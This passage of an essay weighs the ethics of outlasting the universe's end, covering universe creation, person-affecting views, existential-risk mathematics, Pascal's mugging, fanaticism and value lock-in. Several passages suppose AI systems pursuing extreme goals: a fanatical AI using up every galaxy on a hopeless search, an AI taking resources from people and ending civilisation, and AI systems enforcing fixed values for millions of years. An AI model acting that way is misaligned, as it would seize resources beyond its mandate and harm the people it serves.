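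Tomasik tries to picture the problem by imagining one bubble above every whole number, and then adding a second bubble above every multiple of 25. By the usual mathematical test there are as many bubbles as before, even though there seem to be more, because the old bubbles and the new collection can be paired off exactly. Measure might capture the difference, since the first 100 numbers now have 104 bubbles instead of 100, an increase of 4%. But that percentage depends on the order of the numbers. If they are listed as 25, 1, 50, 2, 75, 3 and so on, with every second number a multiple of 25, the same extra bubbles make an increase of 50%. Unlike numbers, universes have no standard order.

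Alan Guth gives another reason to doubt that universe-making would add much. In his 1997 book, quoted by Reducing Suffering, he says that if inflation is eternal, the number of universes grows exponentially over times as short as 10⁻³⁷ seconds, so a civilisation that takes billions of years to develop has no apparent chance of competing. He adds that a laboratory universe would start its own chain of inflation, so he leaves open whether a very advanced civilisation could do better.

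Tomasik still feels strongly that extra universes matter, but he says he could change his mind if the idea of counting universes turned out to be confused. If there are only finitely many universes, adding one increases the total. The value of starting a universe may therefore depend on how many others exist, and people in this universe may never be able to find that out.

Infinite value also supports far too many conclusions, since even a tiny chance of it has infinite expected value. In a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, philp applies this reasoning to Dyson's plan for endless thought and concludes that a £4 oat latte is infinitely justified, because it might help somebody write an important forum post. An escape plan would be worth no more than the latte, since both would have infinite expected value.

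### If new universes would contain suffering

Turchin thinks surviving the end of the universe would let people create many more happy minds. Tomasik believes making new universes would be very bad because it would create infinite suffering.

His argument starts with Linde's suggestion that as little as a milligram of inflating matter might produce infinitely many universes. Chance events during inflation would set the starting conditions in each one. Suppose that each universe independently has some probability p, however small, of containing terrible suffering. The chance that none of n universes contains any is

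(1 − p)ⁿ,

which falls towards zero as n grows. With infinitely many universes, the probability is 1 that infinitely many of them contain such suffering. If inflation produces every possible history, as Tomasik thinks it would, one experiment would cause infinitely many acts of torture and infinitely many repetitions of the Holocaust.

The same reasoning predicts infinitely many happy lives, so the argument also needs a moral premise. Tomasik offers several, including that creating a life of suffering is worse than failing to create a happy one, and that a good end doesn't justify torturing people to reach it. Someone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering would want to know the balance between them, and there is no obvious way to weigh one infinity against another. Shulman's reply applies to happiness as well as suffering, because if making universes changes only the measure, it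 increases the total amount of neither.

Zeeya Merali, a science writer, asked some of the physicists working on how to make universes whether doing so would be ethical. Eduardo Guendelman compared the decision to having children, who will also experience pain and joy, though parents can at least look after a child. Nobuyuki Sakai, whose group proposed the monopole method, agreed that society should eventually worry about the question but thought it could wait, because such an experiment is at least decades away.

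Tomasik also asked about 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, whether they would favour creating universes in a laboratory. Of these, 37 said yes and 62 said no. The sample wasn't random. If it had been, the margin of error would have been about 10 percentage points either way, and the majority against would probably be real. Few of the respondents can have thought about the question before, and Tomasik himself wanted more surveys. Even a perfect survey would only show what people prefer. He suspects that most people underestimate how bad extreme suffering is because they have never experienced it, and he doesn't expect a superintelligence to share human psychology.

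A longer future might not be a better one, even if nobody creates a universe in a laboratory. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* considers the argument that human life has improved over the centuries and may go on improving, but objects that most of this progress has benefited a narrow range of beings. It may therefore be a poor guide to how farmed animals or digital minds will be treated. If the future after the stars burn out would be bad on balance, W is negative in Turchin's bet, and a higher chance of success makes the bet worse.

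Anyone who agrees with Tomasik still has a reason to care what an AI's goals would lead it to do about the end of the universe. They would want designers to make sure that the AI never starts a new universe, which is the opposite of what Turchin wants.

### Whether people who may never exist count

In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. Some economists disagree and would discount other people's future welfare, much as the AI in the earlier example discounted its own future years, but this is hard to defend to the people whose welfare would be discounted.

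Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument. They say nearly all moral philosophers favour a rate of zero, but in a survey they cite, only 38% of economists who study the subject agreed. Some philosophers propose giving extra weight to one's own contemporaries instead. If that weight is a fixed multiple, it has far less effect than a discount rate. If each person alive today counted a thousand times as much as a future person, 10²⁴ future lives would still count for as much as 10²¹ present ones.

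Person-affecting views in ethics pose a more serious challenge. They hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If everyone died tomorrow, the people who would have been born later wouldn't be worse off, because they would never exist. The deaths of the people now alive would still be terrible, but the 10²⁴ missing lives would add nothing to the loss.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this matters less for AI. A superintelligence that is misaligned or controlled by a dictator might rule over an enormous population for as long as civilisation lasts. Large numbers of people or digital minds would exist either way, and the value of improving their lives doesn't depend on whether creating extra happy people is good. On the strictest person-affecting views, the two futures still couldn't be compared, because they would contain different individuals. Greaves and MacAskill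 find those views implausible for that reason.

Their reply doesn't help with starting a universe, because its inhabitants wouldn't exist unless somebody made it. On a person-affecting view, the chance to create them is no reason to do so. Lasting longer in this universe would also mostly add people who would otherwise never exist. The exception is anyone alive today who might live that long, so on this view Turchin's hopes for life extension matter much more than the number of future minds.

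Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how much depends on who counts. He considers only people who already exist, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine, and a superintelligence might provide it. His simplest model asks only whether launching one would increase people's life expectancy. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if it went well. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. With a probability d of disaster, launching increases life expectancy when

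(1 − d) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when d is less than about 97%.

The 97% figure comes from the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and isn't a recommendation to accept that chance of killing everyone. The model leaves out how the gains are distributed and values a person's thousandth extra year as much as the first. The paper's more detailed models allow for diminishing returns, progress in safety and extra priority for people who are worse off. Their results still suggest that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and in many of the models the best course is to reach the necessary technology quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. When Bostrom posted the paper online, he said he had left an impersonal analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, for future work. He has also said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance as a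 complete view.

In 2003 he had calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower the risk by one percentage point. In the person-affecting model, every year of delay is instead a year in which people now alive die. The two approaches give different answers about when to build a superintelligence, but the end of the universe doesn't affect either answer, because a year or two of delay is negligible beside a billion-year future, and a life of 1,400 years would be over long before the Sun changed much.

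### What later risks do to the total

The large estimates also assume that humanity will survive long enough to enjoy the future. The philosopher David Thorstad tests this in *High risk, low reward* with a simple model. Let v be the value of each century and r the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, has put the risk by 2100 at one in six, so some people who worry about extinction believe the risk is close to 20%.

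Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves every later century's risk alone. The chance of getting through this century goes up by fr. The reward for getting through it is v + V, which equals v/r, so the expected gain is

fr × v/r = fv.

Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century of human life, however high the risk is, because the survivors would face the same risk in the next century. A century of human life is enormously valuable, but far less valuable than 10²⁴ lives.

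Thorstad's sum goes on forever, so his model already describes a universe that never ends. If the universe instead stopped after 10¹¹ centuries, around the time the last ordinary stars form, a risk of 0.1% per century would make the fraction of expected value lost 0.999 raised to the power of 10¹¹. That is a decimal point followed by more than 43 million zeros before the first nonzero digit. The loss would reach 1% only if the risk were no more than about one in 20 billion per century, so a civilisation facing a higher risk has almost nothing to gain from surviving the end of the universe.

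The picture changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad considers the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level. Suppose that it is 20% per century during the dangerous period. The table shows how many centuries, each as valuable as this one, people would gain by reducing this century's risk by a tenth:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
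|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The large values require the period of danger to be short and the risk afterwards to be close to zero. Thorstad doubts the arguments for expecting this. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but its supporters don't explain how wisdom would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. Another is an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety. In that model, risk comes from consumption, but many pessimists worry most about new technology, which could become even more dangerous.

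A total can also be infinite if the risk keeps falling, but only if it falls fast enough. Suppose that the risks in successive centuries are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), and the expected number of centuries,

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …,

has no limit. If the risks are 2/3, 2/4, 2/5 and so on instead, the expected number is exactly one. Both sets of risks shrink towards zero, and nothing that people could observe in the next few centuries would show which pattern the later ones will follow.

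Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to earlier estimates. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 10⁸ lives. That reduction, though it sounds tiny, has to cover the whole billion years. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century, which is about 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20%.

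Thorstad also reworked a well-known estimate for spending on biosecurity. Under one of its models, saving a year of life cost between $31 and $1,600, but the estimate left out other risks that could kill the same people later. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

These are disagreements about how risk and population will change, so better evidence could settle them in the longtermists' favour. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that people should give some real credence to a future in which the risk is close to zero. Even a small credence greatly raises the expected value of the future. If there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% per century and a 1% chance that it drops to one in a billion,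 the expected value is about 10 million centuries, almost all of it from the second possibility.

This is a good answer to the claim that the stakes can't be astronomical. But it means the value again depends mostly on an unlikely scenario. The argument for surviving the universe needs an even less likely one, in which civilisation lasts long enough for heat death to be its main problem.

An AI might provide that safety. Thorstad mentions the idea that a single superintelligent system could manage every other danger, but he sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. Turchin's scenario depends on something like this system, since the scenario needs a civilisation that can protect itself for as long as the stars last.

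## How to decide when the probability is tiny

Turchin calls the search for a way to survive the end of the universe a form of Pascal's wager, because the prize could be very large even if success is very unlikely. Many people would see that comparison as a reason to reject the bet. Whether they would be right depends on how to treat very small probabilities, and every known approach has serious drawbacks.

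### From Pascal's wager to fanaticism

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that someone who can't tell whether God exists should bet that he does. A believer who is right gains an eternity in heaven, and one who is wrong loses only some worldly pleasures. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so the bet is worth making however unlikely it is that God exists.

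Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, showed that the strange conclusion can arise even when every value is finite, so the problems with infinite value can't fully explain it. In his dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay a larger sum tomorrow. At first Pascal has a good answer. He thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

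The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can supply any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), about the chance of tossing 53 heads in a row. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸). The expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

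so Pascal hands over the wallet.

The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks for a pint in a quiet pub. He appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it, so he doesn't need to claim magical powers. The case for worrying about the end of the universe can take the same form, even when the person making it is sincere.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) bases an example on Dyson's plan for endless thought. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that distributes bednets, which will certainly prevent one death, or to research on computing with positronium (an electron and its antiparticle orbiting each other), which has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value favours the research even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

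Finite numbers can give the same result. The largest of Newberry's scenarios contains 10⁴⁵ future lives. If a project has a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of bringing that future about, its expected value is

10⁴⁵ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 100,000 lives,

which is more than the value of rescuing 99,999 people for certain. But if someone had tried a new project with these odds every second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one had worked would be less than one in 10²².

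Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is always better than a guaranteed modest good. In Wilkinson's definition, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that an ε chance of V is better than a guarantee of v. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because V only has to be larger than v/ε.

### The devil's trades

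Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10 to the power of 50,000 years, but the chance that it works is

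0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻²².

The person will almost certainly die that night.

One response is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism. (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.) Another, which they call timidity, is to refuse one of the trades because at some point no increase in the reward can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The only other response is to say that every ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

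Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of these consequences. The argument works for lives saved as well as for years of life, and for steps much smaller than 0.1%.

Giving up transitivity makes it hard to act on one's preferences. Someone who preferred each ticket to the one before, and the first to the last, could pay a small fee for every trade and end up back with the first ticket. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, though they think their results could reasonably lead someone to take it more seriously.

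### Where fanaticism leads

A fanatic can think a gamble is better than every prize it could give. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize is finite, but the expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no limit. A fanatic who won any prize from this gamble would therefore trade it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that a gamble like this exists for any fanatical theory, even one that doesn't use expected value. The only way to avoid this result is to deny that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case.

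Fanaticism also leads to an obsession with infinity. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life beats any certain good, then the same chance of an endless life must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a case that closely resembles Turchin's bet. Our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are very confident, but not certain, that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff. They can use their resources to create a utopia or to search for a way to achieve that payoff. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. They will continue even as they grow surer that it is hopeless, because the evidence may never reduce the probability of success to zero. A fanatical AI with the goal of outlasting the universe could use up every galaxy within reach on a similar search.

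Today, fanaticism might change few decisions. Flourishing descendants would be in the best position to find an infinite payoff if one exists, so a fanatic and an ordinary longtermist would both want civilisation to survive and do well. But the fanatic would have odd reasons. For example, she would avoid smoking mainly to improve her chance of being alive when someone discovers how to make her life infinitely good, and avoiding lung cancer for its own sake would matter much less to her.

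Doubting fanaticism may not be enough to avoid it. Some philosophers think people should handle uncertainty between moral theories as they handle uncertainty about facts, by maximising expected utility. Under some mild further assumptions, a person's overall utility function is then a weighted sum of the functions belonging to the theories she takes seriously:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ.

If one of these functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum. So a person who gives a fanatical theory any credence has to act like a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas suggest this may be a reason to reject that way of handling moral uncertainty. Someone could instead act on the single theory she finds most credible.

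### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Most people's first objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, since people often treat a 1% chance as if it were zero. In one experiment, people were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were just as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million.

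Another example makes timidity harder to accept. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and will save 1,000 lives if it is. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, but with a 1% risk of a fault that would reduce the number to 999. That looks like an excellent change. She then offers 100,000 lives, or 998 if the fault occurs, and so on. After 1,000 such changes, the machine would save 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it worked and nobody if the fault occurred. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a timid person may have to say the final machine is no better than the original, although every change multiplied the likely number of survivors by ten and at worst saved one fewer person.

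Wilkinson adds a problem about scale for anyone who holds that an ε chance of V, however large V is, can't beat a certain gain of v. If the long shot can beat some smaller certain gain, then multiplying both gains by the same number can reverse the ranking. The person might take a long shot over saving one life for certain, but refuse it when both numbers of lives are a thousand times as large. If the long shot can't beat any certain gain, there must be two probabilities between ε and 1, as close together as one likes, such that the lower chance of saving trillions of people is no better than the higher chance of curing one headache.

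His most surprising argument is about ancient Egypt. Someone who cares about the total value of the world should include the past, and nobody knows exactly how good life was for the Egyptians. Let B be this unknown value. A safe option adds v to it, and a risky option has an ε chance of adding a huge V. Now take any level u, below V, that the total might reach. The safe option helps to reach it only if B falls short by no more than v, while success in the risky option helps even if B falls far short. So the risky option is at least as likely to reach u if

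ε × P(B < u) ≥ P(u − v ≤ B < u).

If B is uncertain enough, this is true for every u, and with a large enough V the risky option is at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given level of value. Even people who reject expected value theory usually agree that such an option is better. For example, B could follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails thin out so slowly that extreme values remain fairly likely. Its width must be at least v/ε. If the safe option saves one life and the risky one has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a width of a million lives is enough.

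Someone who would refuse the long shot if she knew all about Egypt may therefore have to accept it because she is uncertain about Egypt. Wilkinson makes the problem worse with a second case, in which the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to learn. The same person could spend years on research that would remove her uncertainty. She already knows she would refuse the long shot whatever she found, but she has to accept it until she has done the research.

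These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that fanaticism is true. Wilkinson admits that someone may know enough about Egypt to rule out the distribution his argument depends on. For odds of 1 in 10⁴⁰, that distribution would have to be about 10⁴⁰ lives wide, so the uncertainty would have to extend to other galaxies too. He also relies on the intuition that Egypt is irrelevant after dismissing the intuition that fanaticism is absurd. He can answer that the first intuition is easier to trust because it doesn't require imagining a very small number.

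### Ignoring the smallest chances

In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of this in 2019, partly because people only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of bets, but nobody can place enough bets in a lifetime to expect a win at odds of one in a quadrillion.

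Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for someone choosing how to spend her own life. But he says what matters morally is how well the world goes, and many people's decisions affect that. If they all take long shots, some will succeed. That reasoning holds for independent bets, such as funding thousands of unrelated medical experiments. But attempts to start a universe aren't independent, because if the laws of physics forbid it, every civilisation's attempt will fail.

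A threshold is also hard to define. Suppose the devil offers ten happy years with probability 1/2. If we count those years as a single outcome, its probability is far above any sensible threshold. But the years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. A rule that ignored all of these outcomes would make the offer worthless. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. But under the repaired rule, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

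A threshold isn't much use for the end of the universe without a good estimate of the probability. The six conditions for sending part of an AI into a new universe had a combined chance of 1.6% on one set of guesses and one in a million on another. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would keep the scenario on the first set of guesses and exclude it on the second.

Even a well-chosen threshold may not rule out concern for the far future. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, according to a summary of the paper, that longtermism can survive discounting small probabilities. A threshold excludes only arguments that depend on tiny probabilities, and some of the dangers longtermists worry about may be fairly likely.

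### Capping value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. If no future could be worth more than 10¹⁵ lives, a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of any future would be worth at most 10⁻²⁵ lives, and the certain rescue would be worth far more.

The drawback of a cap is that a good enough world would have almost no room for improvement. If distant galaxies were already full of happy people, lifting hundreds of millions of people here out of extreme poverty would add next to nothing. A cap also leads to extreme caution about good outcomes. Suppose ten billion happy years bring a life very close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas describe two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives those ten billion years and tails gives an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails gives an hour and one second of misery. Someone who accepts the cap would choose the first toss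 to avoid the extra second of misery.

A cap doesn't rule out all long shots. Imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that earlier generations were happy too. Its people can choose an action that would give everyone a modest benefit if the historians are right, or one that would help only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory is true and the past was terrible. If the historians are right, the world is already near the cap and the modest benefit hardly counts, so the people may have to bet on the conspiracy theory.

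It might still be sensible to cap an AI's goals, since an easily satisfied AI has less reason to gamble. But a cap wouldn't guarantee restraint, because the AI that kept recounting its 32 paperclips also had a capped goal.

A lower limit is harder to defend than an upper one. It implies that once there is enough suffering, more makes almost no difference, so an AI with such a limit might hardly care whether it created another universe full of misery.

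### When tiny chances point both ways

A well-known weakness of Pascal's wager is that other gods may exist. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives the example of a God of Atheism who hides from the world to test people's scepticism and punishes believers forever. Similarly, a mysterious stranger might reward people who refuse to give their wallets to muggers. If these opposing possibilities are as likely and as important as the original ones, they cancel them out.

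Arguments about AI can also support opposite conclusions. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* sets the perhaps infinite loss from an AI that exterminates humanity against possible infinite losses from never building AI. The second possibility comes from Asimov's *The Last Question*.

But nearly equal chances don't fully cancel out. Suppose that a policy has a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of creating 10⁴⁵ lives, and a 0.999 in 10⁴⁰ chance of preventing the same number. The probabilities differ by only 10⁻⁴³, but that gives the policy an expected value of 100 lives, so a fanatic would have a reason to study the difference for as long as she could.

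The argument that opposing chances cancel out is more convincing when nobody can tell which is larger. Giving an AI the goal of outlasting the universe might make survival past the universe's end more likely, but it might also lead the AI to take resources from people and end civilisation long before then. If designers have no evidence about which effect is stronger, the size of the possible benefit gives them no reason to choose that goal.

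### Shrinking the estimate

Karnofsky suggested a different remedy for implausibly high estimates, including estimates of how much good a charity does. An estimate is only evidence, so a careful person should combine it with her earlier belief, which statisticians call a prior. The less reliable the estimate, the closer she should stay to her prior.

Suppose that the prior for the value of a project is a normal distribution, the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate of x then arrives with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes' rule gives an adjusted estimate of

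x / (1 + s²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 10/101, or about 0.1, while an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001. So if the error grows along with the claim, the mugger eventually makes his offer less attractive by promising more. Better evidence would still help him, since an estimate of 1,000 with an error of only 10 shrinks to about 9.9.

The result depends heavily on the tails of the prior. On the normal curve, a true value of 10 is about 2 × 10⁻²² times as likely as a value near 0, so weak evidence can hardly make it credible. On a Cauchy curve of width 1, it is about 1/101 times as likely. The same evidence can then do much more, and the estimate shrinks less:

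| Estimate and error | Adjusted, normal prior | Adjusted, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ± 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 ± 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 ± 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

With the Cauchy prior, the adjusted estimate levels off at about 0.95 as claims get larger, instead of falling towards zero. With a fatter-tailed prior, the mugging can work again. If the prior probability of a value x is proportional to 1/x^1.5, for example, the adjusted estimate rises roughly as the square root of the claim, so the mugger can get whatever he wants by promising enough.

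Nobody knows which prior suits attempts to outlast the universe. Most ordinary projects do modest good, which favours a prior with thin tails. But a few inventions, such as vaccines, have done vastly more good than most, which favours fatter tails. Either way, an estimate of the value of escape is too uncertain to multiply by a probability and treat the answer as a measurement. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with similar advice. Pascal's friend Arnauld tells him to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

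### Extinction from AI is a different kind of bet

Published estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone this century are much too high for the worry to be a Pascal's mugging, though people sometimes dismiss it as one. In September 2026 The Irish Times reported that a researcher at Anthropic had put the chance of AI killing all humans by 2030 at more than 10%. It also described a study in which 89 "superforecasters" (people with better-than-average forecasting records) and other experts put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%.

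A 0.38% chance is about 1 in 263, slightly less than the chance of tossing eight heads in a row. It is 38 trillion times the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger keeping his promise. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100 and even 1 in 10,000, but get confused at around 1 in a billion. Both estimates are well within the range that people can reason about.

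With about eight billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, without counting later generations. A rule that ignores probabilities below 1 in 100,000 wouldn't exclude this risk, and a cap on the value of the far future wouldn't change the estimate. Someone can reject fanaticism completely and still consider this one of the world's most serious risks.

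The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that she doubts we can learn much about the world from such predictions. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she takes the wide range of estimates as a sign that everyone is clueless. In 2023, for example, a group of nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. Véliz suspects that some warnings are partly marketing, and she worries that frightened people will hand power to anyone who promises safety.

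Her doubts are a good reason not to rely on any one figure, but they don't show that the probability is tiny. People can be confident that 53 coin tosses won't all come up heads because they understand coins, and nobody understands future AI systems nearly that well. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that the superforecasters' figure is right, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Her estimate of the risk is then about 1 in 26,000, or about 300,000 expected deaths.

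A better objection is that one person's chance of preventing extinction may be tiny even if extinction is fairly likely. If the risk is 0.38% and $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, that money has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of preventing extinction. A $100 donation has a ten-millionth of that chance, or about 1 in 260 billion, so a donor who ignored such small chances would give nothing.

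But ten million donors who reasoned this way would together turn down a 1 in 26,000 chance of saving eight billion people. On average, their money would save about 300,000 people now alive, compared with 250,000 if spent on bednets at the rate Greaves and MacAskill used. The donors can judge the whole programme by its combined effect, so the comparison doesn't rely on a minute chance of an enormous future. However, the 1% assumption behind it could be far too optimistic.

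Combining donations doesn't help in the same way with the end of the universe. Even a large programme today could have only a tiny chance of making the difference, because the number of contributors doesn't affect whether physics allows an escape, and a superintelligence could take up the problem later without their help. The chance that something can outlast the universe may not itself be tiny, since the earlier guesses went as high as 5%, but a case for funding such a programme may still have to rely on fanaticism.

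## Whether anything done now would change the far future

Someone can accept that outlasting the universe would be enormously valuable and still leave the problem to later minds, who will know more physics. Heat death is at least trillions of years away, so nobody needs an escape plan soon, and nobody will ever use one if civilisation ends this century. On this view, the best way to help the very far future now is ordinary work on near-term risks, such as preventing an AI catastrophe.

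The point about physics is particularly strong because the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating undermined both Dyson's plan and Tipler's. A superintelligence could presumably redo all of today's work on the subject quickly and with better data.

Postponing the decision assumes that later minds will still have the choice. Turchin replies that they may not, because people could soon fix the goals of a dominant AI or launch self-copying probes that nobody can call back. Either act would make the decision for later minds, even if people had meant to leave it to them.

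### Probes that nobody can call back

Turchin takes his picture of the launch from *Eternity in six hours*, a paper about aliens in which Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within its reach. Their result makes it more puzzling that no alien probes have arrived here. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that nature does and automate any task.

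Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, launch the material into orbit and turn it into mirrors, which collect more sunlight for more mining. Making the mirrors takes five years, but each round starts with far more power than the last, and the machines use up Mercury in 31 years. The mirrors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures much of its light.

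The swarm powers a launcher, such as a giant electromagnetic gun. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build whatever it needs, including copies of itself. (An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it builds an oak tree.) Almost everything else the probe carries is fuel for slowing down at its destination.

| Rocket for slowing down | Mass at launch | Share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
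|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Sending two fusion probes to each galaxy takes about 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, and the Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. If the swarm turns a third of that into useful power and the launcher wastes half, the launch takes

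1.37 × 10³⁰ / (3.8 × 10²⁶ × 1/3 × 1/2) ≈ 21,600 seconds,

which is the six hours in the title.

The fastest design is sensitive to dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe, so Armstrong and Sandberg plan for 40 probes per galaxy to get one through. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, each of the most distant galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes. The six-hour figure also depends on the tiny payload. With a 500-tonne payload, the fusion design would need all of the swarm's power for 11,400 years.

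Even after a successful launch, a recall message could catch up with the probes, because radio travels faster than any probe. If space weren't expanding, a message sent ten years after launch would reach a probe travelling at 99% of light speed 1,000 years after launch, and one travelling at 50% of light speed after only 20 years. The expansion of space eventually puts distant galaxies beyond the reach of new messages, but for most of the galaxies in the table that takes billions of years. So a recall would fail mainly because the probe had no instruction to obey it. Its makers might leave that instruction out because an enemy could forge a recall. Some groups might also launch probes to escape from a stronger power, as Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, and those groups would be unlikely to want probes that are easy to control from home.

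Waiting would put only a very small share of galaxies out of reach. The maximum range of the fastest probes shrinks by roughly one light year per year, which removes about one galaxy a year from the four billion they could reach. A civilisation that took 10,000 years to decide what its probes should do would lose about 0.0002% of those galaxies.

It might not get 10,000 years, though. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation with no use for the rest of the universe might still launch probes first, for fear that somebody else would take it. This is a good reason to agree, before anyone can launch, on who may do so and whether probes must accept new orders. But people could settle both questions without knowing anything about heat death.

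### Values that could outlast their makers

Lock-in means that values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. Past rulers who wanted this had to rely on successors, who could change their minds or misread their instructions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, would remove these obstacles. A computer can store a detailed record of somebody's values and correct any copying errors. AI systems with those values could then run an institution and check one another against the original record. They thought the institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if no outside rival could overthrow it.

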